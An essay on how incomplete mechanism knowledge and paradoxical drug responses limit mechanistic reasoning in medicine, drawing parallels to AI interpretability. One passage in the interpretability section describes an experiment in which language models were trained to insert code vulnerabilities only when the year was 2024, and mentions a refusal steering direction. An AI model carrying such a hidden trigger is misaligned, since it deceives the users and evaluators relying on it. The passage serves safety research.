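# Incomplete mechanism knowledge and paradoxical responses as limits on mechanistic reasoning, in medicine and in AI interpretability

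## What mechanistic reasoning is, in medicine and in AI

Mechanistic reasoning means predicting what an intervention will do from knowledge of how its target works. A doctor reasons this way when they expect a drug to prevent heart attacks because it lowers cholesterol. Since the early 1990s, advocates of evidence-based medicine have urged doctors not to rely on such predictions alone, and philosophers of medicine have debated how much to distrust them. Like doctors, researchers who study the inner workings of AI systems now need to know when understanding how something works justifies a prediction about an untested case.

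### Mechanisms, outcomes and studies

A mechanism is an arrangement of parts and activities that produces some effect. Howick (2011), in *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning*, quotes three more exact definitions from philosophers of science, which he regards as similar enough for his purposes. Machamer, Darden and Craver define a mechanism as entities and activities organised to produce regular changes from a start to a finish. Glennan defines it as a complex system whose parts interact according to direct causal laws. Cartwright defines it as a stable arrangement of components that gives rise to fairly stable relations between inputs and outputs. The heart and the liver are mechanisms under all of these definitions.

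Aronson, La Caze and colleagues (2018), in *The use of mechanistic evidence in drug approval*, also count as mechanisms processes that carry something along a path, such as the signal that travels from an artificial pacemaker to the heart. Most of the definitions include some regularity, which would make a mechanism useful for prediction. The clinical pharmacologist Aronson is more guarded about drugs in *When I use a word . . . Mechanisms and evidence*, where he defines a mechanism as going along with its effect "depending on the milieu".

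Howick defines mechanistic reasoning as an "inferential chain (or web)" that links an intervention to an outcome through the relevant mechanisms. His example is hormone replacement therapy, which many doctors once expected to protect women's hearts. The body absorbs, distributes and breaks down a swallowed dose of estrogen, which then binds to receptors on various cells. This supposedly lowers blood fats, widens blood vessels and makes clotting less likely, which should in turn mean fewer heart attacks, strokes and deaths. A randomized trial later went against this conclusion, at least for women over 60. The reasoning is a web as much as a chain because the paths divide after the receptors and meet again at the heart. At every link, the reasoner needs a correct description of the mechanism and some knowledge of what happens to it when somebody intervenes.

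The chain must end in an outcome that patients care about. Howick calls this a patient-relevant outcome, one that makes people feel better or live longer. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016) similarly defines a clinical outcome as one that reflects how a person "feels, functions or survives". Such outcomes can take years to observe, so researchers often measure a surrogate outcome instead, such as cholesterol for heart attacks. Doctors adopted antiarrhythmic drugs using a steadier heart rhythm as a surrogate for survival, but later trials found the drugs useless or harmful.

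Using a surrogate involves some mechanistic reasoning, since somebody has to infer the effect on the patient's health from the measurement. The working group grades surrogates by how well data support that inference. A "validated" surrogate has a clear mechanistic rationale and clinical data showing that a change in the surrogate predicts a specific benefit. A "reasonably likely" surrogate can have a strong mechanistic rationale but not enough clinical data to count as validated. The regulator may still approve a drug for a serious disease based on such a surrogate, but it has required further trials afterwards.

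The main alternative to mechanistic reasoning is the comparative clinical study, in which researchers compare outcomes between people who receive a treatment and people who do not. The researchers don't have to know why the treatment works, and Howick describes the mechanism in such a study as mostly a "black box". In an observational study, they only record who took the treatment. In a randomized trial, the strictest kind, they assign people to groups by chance, which in a large trial tends to even out differences between the groups, including ones nobody thought to measure.

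A trial measures a treatment's effect in the people who took part. Aronson and colleagues use "efficacy" for an effect in the study population under controlled conditions and "effectiveness" for an effect in the population that doctors want to treat. Inferring effectiveness from efficacy requires extrapolation, the application of a result to cases that nobody studied, even when the trial was excellent.

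### A story, evidence for a mechanism, and evidence from a mechanism

People who disagree about "mechanistic evidence" sometimes mean different things by it. Suppose a doctor worries that one drug will interfere with another. She may have only a plausible story, that the first drug slows the breakdown of the second. If a laboratory then shows that the first drug inhibits CYP3A4, an enzyme that breaks down certain drugs, she has evidence for a mechanism. If she then concludes that patients who take both drugs will have an interaction, she is using evidence from a mechanism. The enzyme example comes from an article on mechanisms from the Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine, which treats that last step as a hypothesis to test in living patients.

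*Reinforced reasoning in medicine* (Auker‐Howlett and Wilde, 2019) holds that mechanistic reasoning has to start from evidence of the underlying mechanisms, and that a psychologically compelling story does not qualify.

Aronson and colleagues use the terms "evidence for" and "evidence from" a mechanism because "mechanistic evidence" can mean either. Evidence for a mechanism can come from test-tube experiments, imaging, autopsies, animal studies, computer simulations, established biochemistry or clinical studies. Aronson divides it further into evidence that the mechanism exists and evidence that it produces the outcome, and how. Evidence from a mechanism is an inference drawn from a mechanism taken as established, such as that a treatment will help.

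A mechanism can be well established and still provide only weak evidence that a treatment will work. The philosopher Miriam Solomon makes this point with hormone replacement, in an argument that Auker‐Howlett and Wilde describe in order to answer it. Researchers had strong evidence that the hormones changed blood lipids, but in her view they had weak evidence, or perhaps none, that the treatment would prevent deaths from heart disease.

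A clinical trial can also be a mechanistic study, depending on the question it is used to answer. A trial that measures a drug's effect on cholesterol is a clinical study if the question is whether the drug lowers cholesterol. If the question is whether the drug prevents heart attacks, the same trial is a mechanistic study in the scheme of Aronson and colleagues, because it fills in an intermediate step. A trial that counts heart attacks can give indirect evidence that some mechanism connects the drug to the outcome, but it normally leaves the details unknown.

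Howick and the philosopher Jon Williamson disagreed on this point. Williamson holds, with Federica Russo, that establishing a causal claim takes evidence of a linking mechanism as well as evidence that the cause makes a difference to the effect. He wrote to Howick that a randomized trial could itself supply evidence of the mechanism, and he worried that they were talking at cross-purposes. Howick replied that he could not see how to get such evidence from a trial without circularly assuming that every effect has a mechanism. He also doubted that such evidence would help anyone judge a treatment unless it supported an inference from the mechanism to the treatment's effects. Much of the exchange concerns the difference between evidence for a mechanism and evidence from one. Howick counts only the inference from a mechanism as evidence, and he treats a description of the mechanism, even a true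 one, as just an ingredient of that inference.

### Where evidence-based medicine ranks it

*Evidence based medicine*, a standard statement of the movement's position, defines evidence-based medicine as the "conscientious, explicit, and judicious use of current best evidence" in caring for individual patients. The movement's similarly titled founding paper, *Evidence-Based Medicine* (1992), says the new approach no longer stresses intuition, unsystematic clinical experience, or "pathophysiologic rationale", meaning reasoning from how a disease disturbs the body, as sufficient grounds for a decision. The word "sufficient" implies that a doctor may still reason from mechanisms, as long as the decision does not rest on that alone. *The state of mechanistic research in the evidence‐based medicine era* (Berg, Durrer and colleagues, 2025) describes the movement as a reaction against a style of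 medicine that had relied on mechanistic theories for most of the twentieth century.

Its best-known tools are rankings of evidence. For the question of whether a treatment helps, the table that Howick, Chalmers and colleagues (2011), in *The Oxford 2011 Levels of Evidence*, drew up has five levels:

| Level | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | Systematic review of randomized trials, or a randomized trial within a single patient |
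| 2 | One randomized trial, or an observational study with a dramatic effect |
| 3 | Controlled study without randomization that follows groups over time |
| 4 | Case series, case-control study, or comparison with past patients |
| 5 | Mechanism-based reasoning |

Mechanism-based reasoning also comes last for diagnosis, screening and the harms of treatment. The table has no fifth level for the questions of how common a problem is and what happens without treatment.

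The Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine's guide to the levels presents the ranking in the table as a short-cut to the likely best evidence for clinicians who have only a few minutes to search. The guide does not claim to judge quality definitively, since a study from a lower level will sometimes be stronger than one from a higher level. Berg and colleagues similarly interpret the position of mechanistic studies as a measure of how directly they can inform clinical decisions, not of their scientific worth.

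Other schemes leave mechanisms out. Howick notes that GRADE, which he considered arguably the dominant ranking when he wrote, does not include mechanistic evidence. The Oxford centre's article on mechanisms calls it a category error to rank mechanism-based reasoning among kinds of evidence. On this view, a mechanism can suggest a hypothesis or help interpret other evidence, and a well-supported mechanism can make a hypothesis likely before anyone runs a trial. Howick, who helped write the 2011 table, argued that same year, however, that mechanistic reasoning should count as evidence and have a more prominent place if it meets certain quality criteria.

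### The parts of a neural network

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights. Training adjusts the weights until the program's outputs are good. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, puts it, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Mechanistic interpretability research tries to find out what a network has learned by explaining its behaviour through its internal computations. The survey defines a mechanism much as the philosophers do, as an organisation of internal activity, and of the operations on it, that together produce a particular behaviour.

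An activation is the value that a neuron, one unit of the network, takes when the network processes a particular input. Activations change from one input to the next, while the weights stay fixed. Barez and colleagues imagine a neuron whose activation is large whenever the word "blue" appears and close to zero otherwise. If raising that activation also moves the network's output towards blue things, and lowering it moves the output away from them, a researcher can reasonably say that the neuron stands for blue.

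In real networks, many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers look for features instead. A feature is a pattern of activity, usually spread over many neurons, that they interpret as representing something. The activations at some point in the network form a list of numbers *h*, and in the simplest case a feature is a direction *φ* in the same space. The projection of *h* onto *φ* then measures how strongly the feature is present.

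A steering vector is a direction *φ* that researchers add to a model's activations *h* to shift its behaviour. The activations become *h* + *αφ*, where *α* sets the strength of the shift. The standard example is a direction that makes a language model more likely to refuse requests when researchers add it, and less likely when they subtract it.

A circuit is a set of connected components that together produce some behaviour. Suppose a small language model is given the sequence A B C A B and has to predict the next letter. C is a good prediction because it followed B earlier. In a two-layer model, researchers traced this prediction to two kinds of attention heads, which are components that move information between positions in the text. The first kind copies information about each letter into the next position, so the position holding C also contains information about B. At the second B, the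 other kind finds the position with this copied information, which holds C, and the model predicts C.

Ablation is a way to check such a story. Researchers remove a component's signal, or overwrite it with zero, an average value or the value it takes on some other input, and see what changes. If *M* is a score for the output, such as how strongly the model favours the right answer, then

effect of the component = *M*(normal run) − *M*(run with the component overwritten).

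A large difference means that the component contributed to the answer on that input. Such experiments on the A B C A B circuit are evidence for a mechanism. A researcher who used the circuit to predict that the model will continue untested kinds of repeated patterns would be using evidence from a mechanism.

The medical dispute bears on AI because some people want to make inferences of that second sort about safety. Developers mostly judge a model by its outputs on a finite set of test inputs, treating it as a black box much as a clinical study treats the body, and good behaviour on those inputs may not carry over to others. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers trained language models to write secure code when the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Anyone who tested such a model only on 2023 prompts would have found nothing wrong. Their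 survey lists safety guarantees that must hold beyond the tested inputs among the purposes for which mechanistic methods are most needed. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which reports research from 2024 on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, expresses the hope that interpretability could become a "test set for safety", a way to tell whether models that look safe in training will be safe in use. The position paper *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) also presents interpretability as a way to make evaluation forward-looking, provided that interpretability claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. The untested case in AI is usually a new input to the same model, while in medicine it is a new treatment or a new patient. In both fields, the prediction depends on knowing enough of the mechanism to say how it will behave under conditions that nobody has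 observed.

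## Incomplete knowledge of mechanisms

The predictions about hormones and heart drugs failed even though much of the biology behind them was correct. Critics of mechanistic reasoning explain such failures by saying that doctors knew only some of the relevant mechanisms. Spelled out, their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To predict a treatment's overall effect on an outcome, a reasoner needs to know every mechanism through which the treatment affects that outcome, and how each one behaves under treatment.
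2. For most treatments, nobody knows all of these mechanisms.
3. An account of the known mechanisms does not reveal what is missing from it.
4. The prediction is therefore unreliable.

The first premise is a little too strong, because the reasoner only needs to know the mechanisms that could change the prediction. But nobody can estimate the strength of a mechanism they have not discovered, so this weaker premise is nearly as demanding in practice, although unknown mechanisms harm some predictions more than others.

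To support the second premise, Howick points to metabolism, which acts on every drug that a patient swallows. He reproduces a small part of a chart of the body's biochemical pathways. Some of the chart's 49 explanatory notes record open questions, such as which of two chemical steps happens first. He argues that while such questions remain open, nobody can be sure which mechanisms a swallowed drug or its breakdown products will eventually activate.

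The third premise is partly about psychology. Wilde (2023), in *The EBM+ movement*, describes a "problem of story-telling", in which a gripping account of a mechanism convinces people too easily and discourages them from investigating further. Readers can't tell from a list of steps between pill and outcome whether any are missing.

Even so, the conclusion follows only if unknown mechanisms also change the result fairly often. If most of them had little effect on it, predictions from partial knowledge would usually be correct. The three premises don't show how often unknown mechanisms change the result, so critics rely heavily on the record of past failures.

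### Four kinds of gap

Sometimes the mechanism described in an account does not exist, and adding detail to the account does not improve it. *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation* (Howick, Glasziou and Aronson, 2013) gives the example of bloodletting, which doctors justified with a plausible but mistaken theory of how the body makes blood.

In other cases the account is correct but omits a mechanism. Doctors gave thalidomide to pregnant women to relieve morning sickness, and it caused severe birth defects through a mechanism nobody had suspected.

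Researchers can also know about a mechanism without knowing what it will do in a patient. In laboratory experiments, the herbal remedy St John's wort makes certain enzymes more active. These enzymes help break down about half of all known drugs, including many steroids, so one would expect steroid levels to fall in people who take the remedy. A clinical study of androgenic steroids found no such fall. Howick and colleagues suggest that the body compensated in some way. This problem is more serious with drugs that help some patients and worsen the same condition in others.

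Finally, the account may stop at a surrogate outcome, which the drug changes just as expected without helping the patient.

These gaps need different remedies. Laboratory work can show that a supposed mechanism does not exist, but it may never reveal one that nobody thought to look for. An experiment in patients can show how a known mechanism behaves under treatment. Only data on the outcome itself can show whether a surrogate predicts it well. Several gaps can also affect the same prediction, as they did with antiarrhythmic drugs.

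### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Many people who survive a heart attack have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's lower chambers. In the 1980s, doctors treated these beats with the drugs encainide and flecainide. The reasoning went roughly as follows:

1. Survivors with frequent extra beats are more likely to die suddenly.
2. The swallowed drug reaches the heart and blocks the sodium channels that help to carry its electrical signals.
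3. This suppresses the extra beats.
4. With fewer extra beats, fewer patients will die suddenly.

The early steps had good support. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989), an editorial written soon after the first results, cites studies in which frequent extra beats predicted death independently of how well the heart pumped. *Effect of Flecainide in Idiopathic Premature Ventricular Contractions and the Induced Cardiomyopathy* (2025) describes a 1983 study in which one intravenous dose of flecainide suppressed the extra beats in all 35 patients.

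The last step was much weaker. Extra beats might cause sudden death, or they might only be a sign of a damaged heart that is likely to fail anyway. In the second case, suppressing them would achieve nothing. Maloney wrote that no data supported the routine use of drugs in patients with frequent extra beats and short runs of rapid rhythm. By then, more than 200,000 people in the United States were taking one of the two drugs, according to the manufacturers.

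The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, tested that last step. According to a copy of its registry record on Veeva's site, 27 centres began enrolling patients in June 1987, with a target of 4,400. The patients had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra beats an hour, with mild symptoms or none. The investigators first gave each patient one of three drugs (encainide, flecainide or moricizine) and used a portable heart monitor to check whether it suppressed the extra beats. Their *Preliminary report* (1989) covers 2,309 patients who entered this phase. The drugs suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them, or 75%, and the investigators then randomly assigned those patients to a drug or a placebo.

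This design isolated the weak step unusually well. Every patient in the comparison had already responded to a drug as step 3 predicted, so failure to suppress the beats could not explain a bad result.

For encainide and flecainide, the results after an average of ten months were:

| Outcome | Drug (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from arrhythmia, or cardiac arrest that the patient survived | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) | 3.6 (1.7 to 8.5) |
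| Death from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) | 2.5 (1.6 to 4.5) |

The 4.5% and 1.2% include cardiac arrests that patients survived, though later accounts often present these figures as deaths. The second row is more important for patients, and it implies about one extra death for every 22 people treated.

The investigators stopped giving both drugs in April 1989. Journal Watch reports that, in the final analysis, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. The trial continued with moricizine and enrolled higher-risk patients, who seemed more likely to benefit. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) reports that the investigators stopped this part early too, because too many patients died of heart problems in their first two weeks on the drug and a long-term benefit had become unlikely.

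"Unsuspected" is too strong a word in Howick and his co-authors' conclusion that the drugs "activated an unsuspected mechanism that increased mortality", because doctors already knew of the danger. Maloney notes that the drugs' official labelling already included a warning that they could make the heart's rhythm worse in some cases. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* (2024) mentions safety data from 1980 and 1985 that linked flecainide to new rhythm disturbances, especially in people with heart disease. But doctors did not know how often the drugs would kill people who were recovering from a heart attack, so they could not weigh that risk against the benefit they expected.

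Researchers still had no agreed explanation for the deaths when the trial ended. *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* (2017), a review of drug safety in cardiology, lists several possible explanations. The drugs may have slowed electrical conduction, which lets an impulse circle back and excite the same tissue again. Poor blood supply and a build-up of the drug may also have contributed. *Flecainide induces a sustained countercurrent dependent effect on RyR2* (2023) treats the slowed conduction as established. Doctors did not need an agreed explanation to stop prescribing the drugs to such patients.

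The 2017 review also describes a later trial of d-sotalol, which acts on a potassium channel. In similar patients, 5.0% died on the drug and 3.1% on placebo, so the increase in deaths was not limited to drugs that block sodium channels.

The scale of the harm outside the trial is less certain. Howick repeats an estimate that antiarrhythmic drugs killed more people every year than died in action in the whole Vietnam War. If all 200,000 American users of encainide and flecainide had faced the same extra risk as the trial's patients, there would have been roughly 9,000 extra deaths in ten months. About 47,000 Americans died in action in Vietnam, so the estimate must either include many more users or other drugs, or be too high.

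### Hormone replacement therapy

The case for hormone replacement therapy looked better, because it rested on observational studies as well as a mechanism. Howick describes a 1987 study that compared 2,656 women who took estrogen with 3,437 who did not and followed them for ten years or more. The women who took it seemed less likely to die from every cause except cancer. Other studies gave similar results. In the 1990s more than one in four American women took estrogen, alone or with the hormone progestin, according to OPB's *The FDA removes a long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* (2025). They took it partly because they believed it would prevent heart disease and dementia.

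In the observational data, women who did not take hormones were also more likely to be murdered. Estrogen could not plausibly have prevented murders, so the two groups must have differed in other ways, such as how they lived, and those differences could also have affected their hearts. The researchers could adjust for smoking, but not for differences they had not measured.

The Women's Health Initiative then ran two large randomized trials in women aged 50 to 79. One tested estrogen plus progestin, and the other tested estrogen alone in women who had had a hysterectomy. Rossouw and colleagues reported the results of the first trial, which had 16,608 participants, in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 2002. They used hazard ratios. A hazard ratio is the rate of an event among treated women divided by the rate among untreated women, so 1 means no difference. The ratio was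 1.29 for coronary heart disease, 1.41 for stroke, 1.26 for breast cancer and 0.66 for hip fracture. The treatment led to about seven extra coronary events a year for every 10,000 women.

The 95% interval for coronary heart disease ran from 1.02 to 1.63. Its lower end was only just above 1, so the trial was better evidence against the expected protection than for harm to the heart. Howick overstates the result when he writes that women on the treatment were more likely to die from heart disease, stroke, dementia and breast cancer. The ratios mostly compared rates of illness, and the overall death rate was nearly the same in both groups (ratio 0.98). The FDA, the US drug regulator, explained in November 2025 that the dementia finding came from separate studies in women aged 65 to 79. The trial of estrogen alone ended in 2004 with more strokes among treated women and no evidence that the treatment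 prevented coronary disease.

Some researchers have tried to reconcile these trials with the earlier evidence through the timing hypothesis, which holds that hormones protect the heart only in women who take them in their fifties. The women in the trials were 63 on average, while the average age at menopause in the United States is 51. If the hypothesis is right, the original account of what estrogen does to blood fats and vessels omitted that the benefit depends on age. Howick notes that many people question the hypothesis, and that even if true it would not justify the treatment for women over 60.

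Regulators have since moved towards treating younger women differently. In 2003, the FDA began adding warnings based on the trials to hormone products, eventually including a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, about heart disease, breast cancer and dementia. In November 2025, it asked manufacturers to remove those three risks from the boxed warning and to add data on women aged 50 to 59, along with advice to consider starting treatment for hot flashes before age 60 or within ten years of menopause. The FDA approved the first six revised labels in February 2026 and three more on 30 October, according to EconoTimes' *FDA Revises Warning Labels for Three More Menopause Patches* (2026). The agency did not convene an advisory committee for the latest changes, and the health researcher Reshma Ramachandran warned that they could make potential harms less visible.

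These decisions do not endorse the original prediction. The warnings about heart disease and breast cancer remain elsewhere on the labels of products that act on the whole body. The FDA approves the drugs for menopausal symptoms and bone loss, not for preventing heart attacks. In February the agency said that randomized studies show fewer deaths and fractures among women who start taking them within ten years of menopause, but it did not say the same about heart disease.

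### Long chains and missing pathways

Some simple arithmetic shows why a chain of plausible steps can mislead. Suppose that a prediction depends on five links, that each is 90% likely to be right, and that the links are independent. The chance that all five are right is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59.

A person who finds each of the five links convincing may feel about 90% sure of the whole chain, when 59% would be more reasonable if each link is 90% likely to be right. With ten such links, the figure falls to 35%. For the five-link chain to reach 90%, each link would have to be about 98% likely to be right.

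Howick warns that we cannot assume independence for mechanisms in the body. The chance that the chain holds is 90% if all five links are right or wrong together, perhaps because they depend on the same laboratory model, and 50% if no two links can be wrong at once. Without knowing how the errors are related, we can say only that the chance is between 50% and 90%.

The calculation also leaves out every pathway not on the list. Let *q* be the chance that no unlisted pathway cancels or reverses the effect, given that the five links are right. The chance that the treatment works in the way described is then 0.59 × *q*. Studying the five links more closely can raise the 0.59 but gives no estimate of *q*. The CAST investigators confirmed in each patient that the drug suppressed the extra beats, which made that link nearly certain, but more of the treated patients died.

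However, a treatment can work even when the proposed explanation is wrong. Doctors used aspirin for about a century before anyone identified how it relieves pain. The 59% is therefore the chance that the explanation is right, which may be lower or higher than the chance that the treatment helps.

### Solomon's argument

Miriam Solomon, whom Auker‐Howlett and Wilde quote, draws the most sweeping conclusion from incompleteness. She argues that mechanisms have further mechanisms beneath them, inserted into them and in the background, and that some can "hijack" others. An account of a few of them gives "an illusion of a complete, often linear, narrative". Since nobody has a theory of everything, she concludes, nobody can know in advance whether a particular intervention will have the intended result.

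More research does not necessarily solve the problem, in her view. She suggests that as scientists learned more about the mechanisms of cystic fibrosis, the complexity they found made it harder to predict what a treatment would do. An early account with three steps may inspire more confidence than a later one with thirty, even though the later one is more accurate.

Solomon argues that evidence-based medicine should not dismiss mechanistic reasoning, because it depends on that reasoning for treatments to test. She relies on a traditional distinction between the context of discovery, in which scientists come up with ideas, and the context of justification, in which they test them. On her view, mechanistic reasoning is valuable for proposing treatments, and comparative studies then provide the evidence.

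Howick starts from much the same premises as Solomon but blames the failures on poorly understood mechanisms, so he can still count reasoning from well-understood ones as evidence. Their disagreement depends partly on what evidence has to do. Solomon's argument is strong if evidence has to show that a treatment will work, but that standard would also exclude many clinical trials. If evidence only has to raise the probability that the treatment will work, her argument proves less. Auker‐Howlett and Wilde point out that Solomon herself says that the more we know about mechanisms, "the more likely we are to make accurate predictions". It is hard to see how knowledge could do that without providing at least some evidence. They add that her argument at most defeats mechanistic reasoning used alone, and leaves open whether mechanisms can support a conclusion when combined with clinical data.

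### How bad is the track record?

To show that missing mechanisms often matter, critics cite many treatments that failed. Solomon writes of "countless examples" of treatments that made scientific sense but did not work in humans. Wilde mentions grommets, small valves that surgeons insert in the eardrum to drain fluid from the middle ear. Doctors now think grommets do not help with that condition, even though the mechanism seems obvious. Prasad (2013), in *Persistent reservations against the premedical and medical curriculum*, adds statins for heart failure caused by poor blood supply. A trial found that statins did not help these patients, although they ought to have.

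Prasad and his colleagues also reviewed practices that later studies contradicted, and found that the most common reason for adopting them had been belief in a mechanism alone. Because the review covered only practices that failed, this finding doesn't show how often practices based on mechanisms fail. Suppose doctors adopted 1,000 practices because of mechanisms and 200 because of trials, and later studies overturned a tenth of each group. Practices based on mechanisms would then account for 100 of the 120 reversals, or 83%, even though both kinds of practice were equally reliable.

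Measuring how often mechanistic reasoning fails would require a list of predictions made before the results were known. Success rates in drug development come closer to this than collections of famous mistakes do. Such collections also tend to leave out successful predictions, because once a trial confirms that a treatment works, people remember the trial rather than the prediction.

It is also unclear how much mechanistic reasoning is to blame. Observational studies supported hormone replacement too, and Howick says that doctors who bled their patients had seen some of them recover. CAST's hypothesis began with a correlation between extra heartbeats and death. These cases do show that a plausible mechanism does not always protect people from misleading data, and it may even make the data more convincing.

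Another objection is that critics count a mechanistic prediction as a failure when a randomized trial contradicts it, which assumes that the trial was right. This looks circular if the question is whether trials are more reliable than mechanistic reasoning. Howick concedes that cases in which trials overturned other evidence do not by themselves show that trials are superior.

He replies that there are independent reasons to trust the trials. Before any trial contradicted the observational studies of hormones, the homicide figures suggested that those studies had compared different kinds of women. Randomization guards against such differences regardless of the treatment or result. Researchers have also spent decades studying how comparative studies go wrong, but in his view they have almost entirely ignored the pitfalls of mechanistic reasoning.

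Trials also have weaknesses. Wilde describes the philosopher John Worrall's argument that randomization makes a serious imbalance in any one factor unlikely but cannot guarantee that every factor is balanced, especially since researchers usually randomize only once. This is a good reason not to treat a single trial as infallible, but it does little to weaken the CAST result, because the difference in deaths was large and both moricizine and d-sotalol later gave bad results in separate comparisons. The reply to the charge of circularity doesn't need trials to be infallible either. The prediction was that fewer patients would die, and a trial tests this by counting deaths, without assuming that any theory of the heart is true.

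Howick also considers the objection that deeper knowledge would solve all these problems. He thinks this objection puts defenders of mechanistic reasoning in a "tight spot", since so many accounts of how treatments act on the body have been mistaken. In his view, they must accept either that well-established mechanisms are the exception in medicine, and reasoning from them is rarely reliable, or that mechanisms don't produce stable and predictable effects. But a defender can accept the first option without the second. The heart may respond to flecainide in a regular way that depends on scarring, blood supply and dose, and the response may still surprise a doctor who knows only that the drug suppresses extra beats.

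## Paradoxical responses and counteracting mechanisms

Some drugs can worsen the condition they are meant to treat. Antiepileptic drugs can cause seizures, antidepressants can deepen depression, and antiarrhythmic drugs can disturb the heart's rhythm, which is probably how they killed patients in CAST. A paradoxical response is an effect opposite to the one a drug's known action would suggest. Howick treats such responses as a separate problem from the difficulty of identifying mechanisms.

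### What counts as a paradoxical response

Hauben and Aronson, who study adverse drug reactions, distinguish three types:

1. The drug worsens the condition for which the doctor prescribed it, as when an antiepileptic drug causes more seizures.
2. The drug brings on a condition that it normally treats, in a patient who is taking it for something else.
3. The drug's effect is the opposite of some part of its known pharmacology but has nothing to do with its usual use. This would happen if a painkiller known to slow the gut gave somebody diarrhoea.

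Drugs that block tumour necrosis factor (TNF), a protein that promotes inflammation, can cause the second type. Doctors use them to treat arthritis, inflammatory bowel disease and psoriasis (an inflammatory skin disease). Yet up to 5% of patients who take them develop psoriasis as a reaction, according to the systematic review *Biologic‐Induced Paradoxical Psoriatic Alopecia*. *Immune shifts in inflammatory skin diseases* offers an explanation. TNF normally signals certain immune cells to mature, and without that signal the cells stay active and keep driving a different kind of inflammation.

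In 2006, Hauben and Aronson listed 67 drugs that sometimes worsen the condition they treat, a count that Howick cites. The list shows that many kinds of drug can do this, but not how many patients are affected. Some paradoxical reactions are common, while others are known only from single case reports. A single report is weak evidence because an illness can get worse during treatment for other reasons.

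Side effects and failures to respond are easy to confuse with paradoxical responses. Suppose a doctor prescribes a drug to lower blood pressure. If the pressure rises, the response is paradoxical. If the patient develops a cough, that is an ordinary side effect, because a cough is not the opposite of what the doctor expected. The birth defects that thalidomide caused were also side effects in this sense. If the pressure doesn't change, the patient has failed to respond. About a third of people with epilepsy continue to have seizures despite treatment, and most of these cases can be explained without supposing that the drugs cause the seizures.

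The effect might also reverse with dose, so that the pressure falls at 10 milligrams and rises at 100. This would surprise a doctor who had only seen low doses, but someone who had measured the effect at every dose could predict it.

Masking occurs when one mechanism cancels or reverses another's contribution. For example, a drug might widen the blood vessels while the kidneys respond by retaining salt, so that blood pressure falls less than it would have. The response is paradoxical only if the salt retention raises the pressure more than the widened vessels lower it. Often, masking just makes a drug weaker than expected.

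### How one drug can have opposite effects

Epileptic seizures occur when large groups of nerve cells fire together. Drugs such as phenytoin and carbamazepine should prevent seizures because they block the sodium channels that nerve cells need to fire. But some nerve cells, called inhibitory interneurons, reduce the firing of other cells, and a drug that suppresses them too much can make a seizure more likely.

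This probably happens in Dravet syndrome, a severe epilepsy that begins in infancy. Most patients have a mutation in the gene SCN1A that impairs a sodium channel that interneurons depend on. In mice with a similar defect, the interneurons had particular trouble firing rapidly. *Paradoxical proepileptic response to NMDA receptor blockade linked to cortical interneuron defect* uses this finding to suggest why phenytoin aggravates some of the patients' seizures. Phenytoin directly reduces firing in excitatory cells, but it also weakens interneurons that are already weak, which lets the excitatory cells fire more.

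Other mutations call for the opposite treatment. *Genetic Convergence of Autism Spectrum Disorder and Epilepsy*, a review from October 2026, describes variants of a related gene, SCN2A, that make a sodium channel overactive and often cause epilepsy in newborns and young infants. Sodium channel blockers may work particularly well for these patients. So a doctor who knows only that a drug blocks sodium channels can't reliably predict whether it will help or harm a patient.

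Whether doctors call a reaction paradoxical depends partly on what they already know. *Pharmacodynamic rationale for the choice of antiseizure medications in the paediatric population* calls worsening paradoxical only when the drug suited the patient's type of epilepsy. Carbamazepine can aggravate absence seizures (brief lapses of awareness), so prescribing it for them is a wrong choice of drug. Under this rule, worsening from phenytoin in Dravet syndrome counts as a wrong choice of drug once doctors know about the interneurons. The review also describes true paradoxical worsening as a non-specific sign of drug intoxication, so some of it may depend on dose.

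A drug can also raise a response in one tissue and lower it in another while acting on the same receptor in the same way. A partial agonist, for example, activates a receptor less strongly than the body's own chemical messenger does. Suppose the messenger produces a response of 100 and the drug a response of 40 (the numbers are invented). In tissue without any messenger, the drug raises the response from 0 to 40. In tissue full of messenger, it replaces the messenger at the receptors and lowers the response from 100 towards 40.

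Other reversals take time, as with beta-blockers in heart failure. These drugs block the receptors through which adrenaline and related messengers stimulate the heart. *Evolution of β-blockers* quotes a warning from 1978 that patients with heart failure are "critically dependent on sympathetic activity to the heart", meaning this stimulation. This mechanistic reasoning led doctors to avoid beta-blockers in heart failure, but later trials showed that several of them, started at low doses, help many such patients live longer. The reasoning was correct about the first days of treatment, when the drugs can weaken the heart's pumping. Over months, however, constant stimulation damages a failing heart, and the drugs protect it from that damage.

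### Antidepressants and age

Many doctors have long believed that antidepressants restore energy before they improve mood. If so, a patient could regain the energy to act on suicidal impulses before the drug relieves them.

In 2009, Stone, Laughren and colleagues, in *Risk of suicidality in clinical trials of antidepressants in adults*, combined 372 placebo-controlled trials with 99,231 participants. Most of the authors worked at the FDA, which had obtained the data from drug companies. They reported odds ratios, the odds of an event on the drug divided by the odds on placebo, so a figure above 1 means more events on the drug. Among participants with psychiatric disorders, the ratios differed greatly by age:

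| Age | Suicidal thoughts or behaviour (95% interval) | Suicidal behaviour only (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 1.62 (0.97 to 2.71) | 2.30 (1.04 to 5.09) |
| 25 to 64 | 0.79 (0.64 to 0.98) | 0.87 (0.58 to 1.29) |
| 65 and over | 0.37 (0.18 to 0.76) | 0.06 (0.01 to 0.58) |

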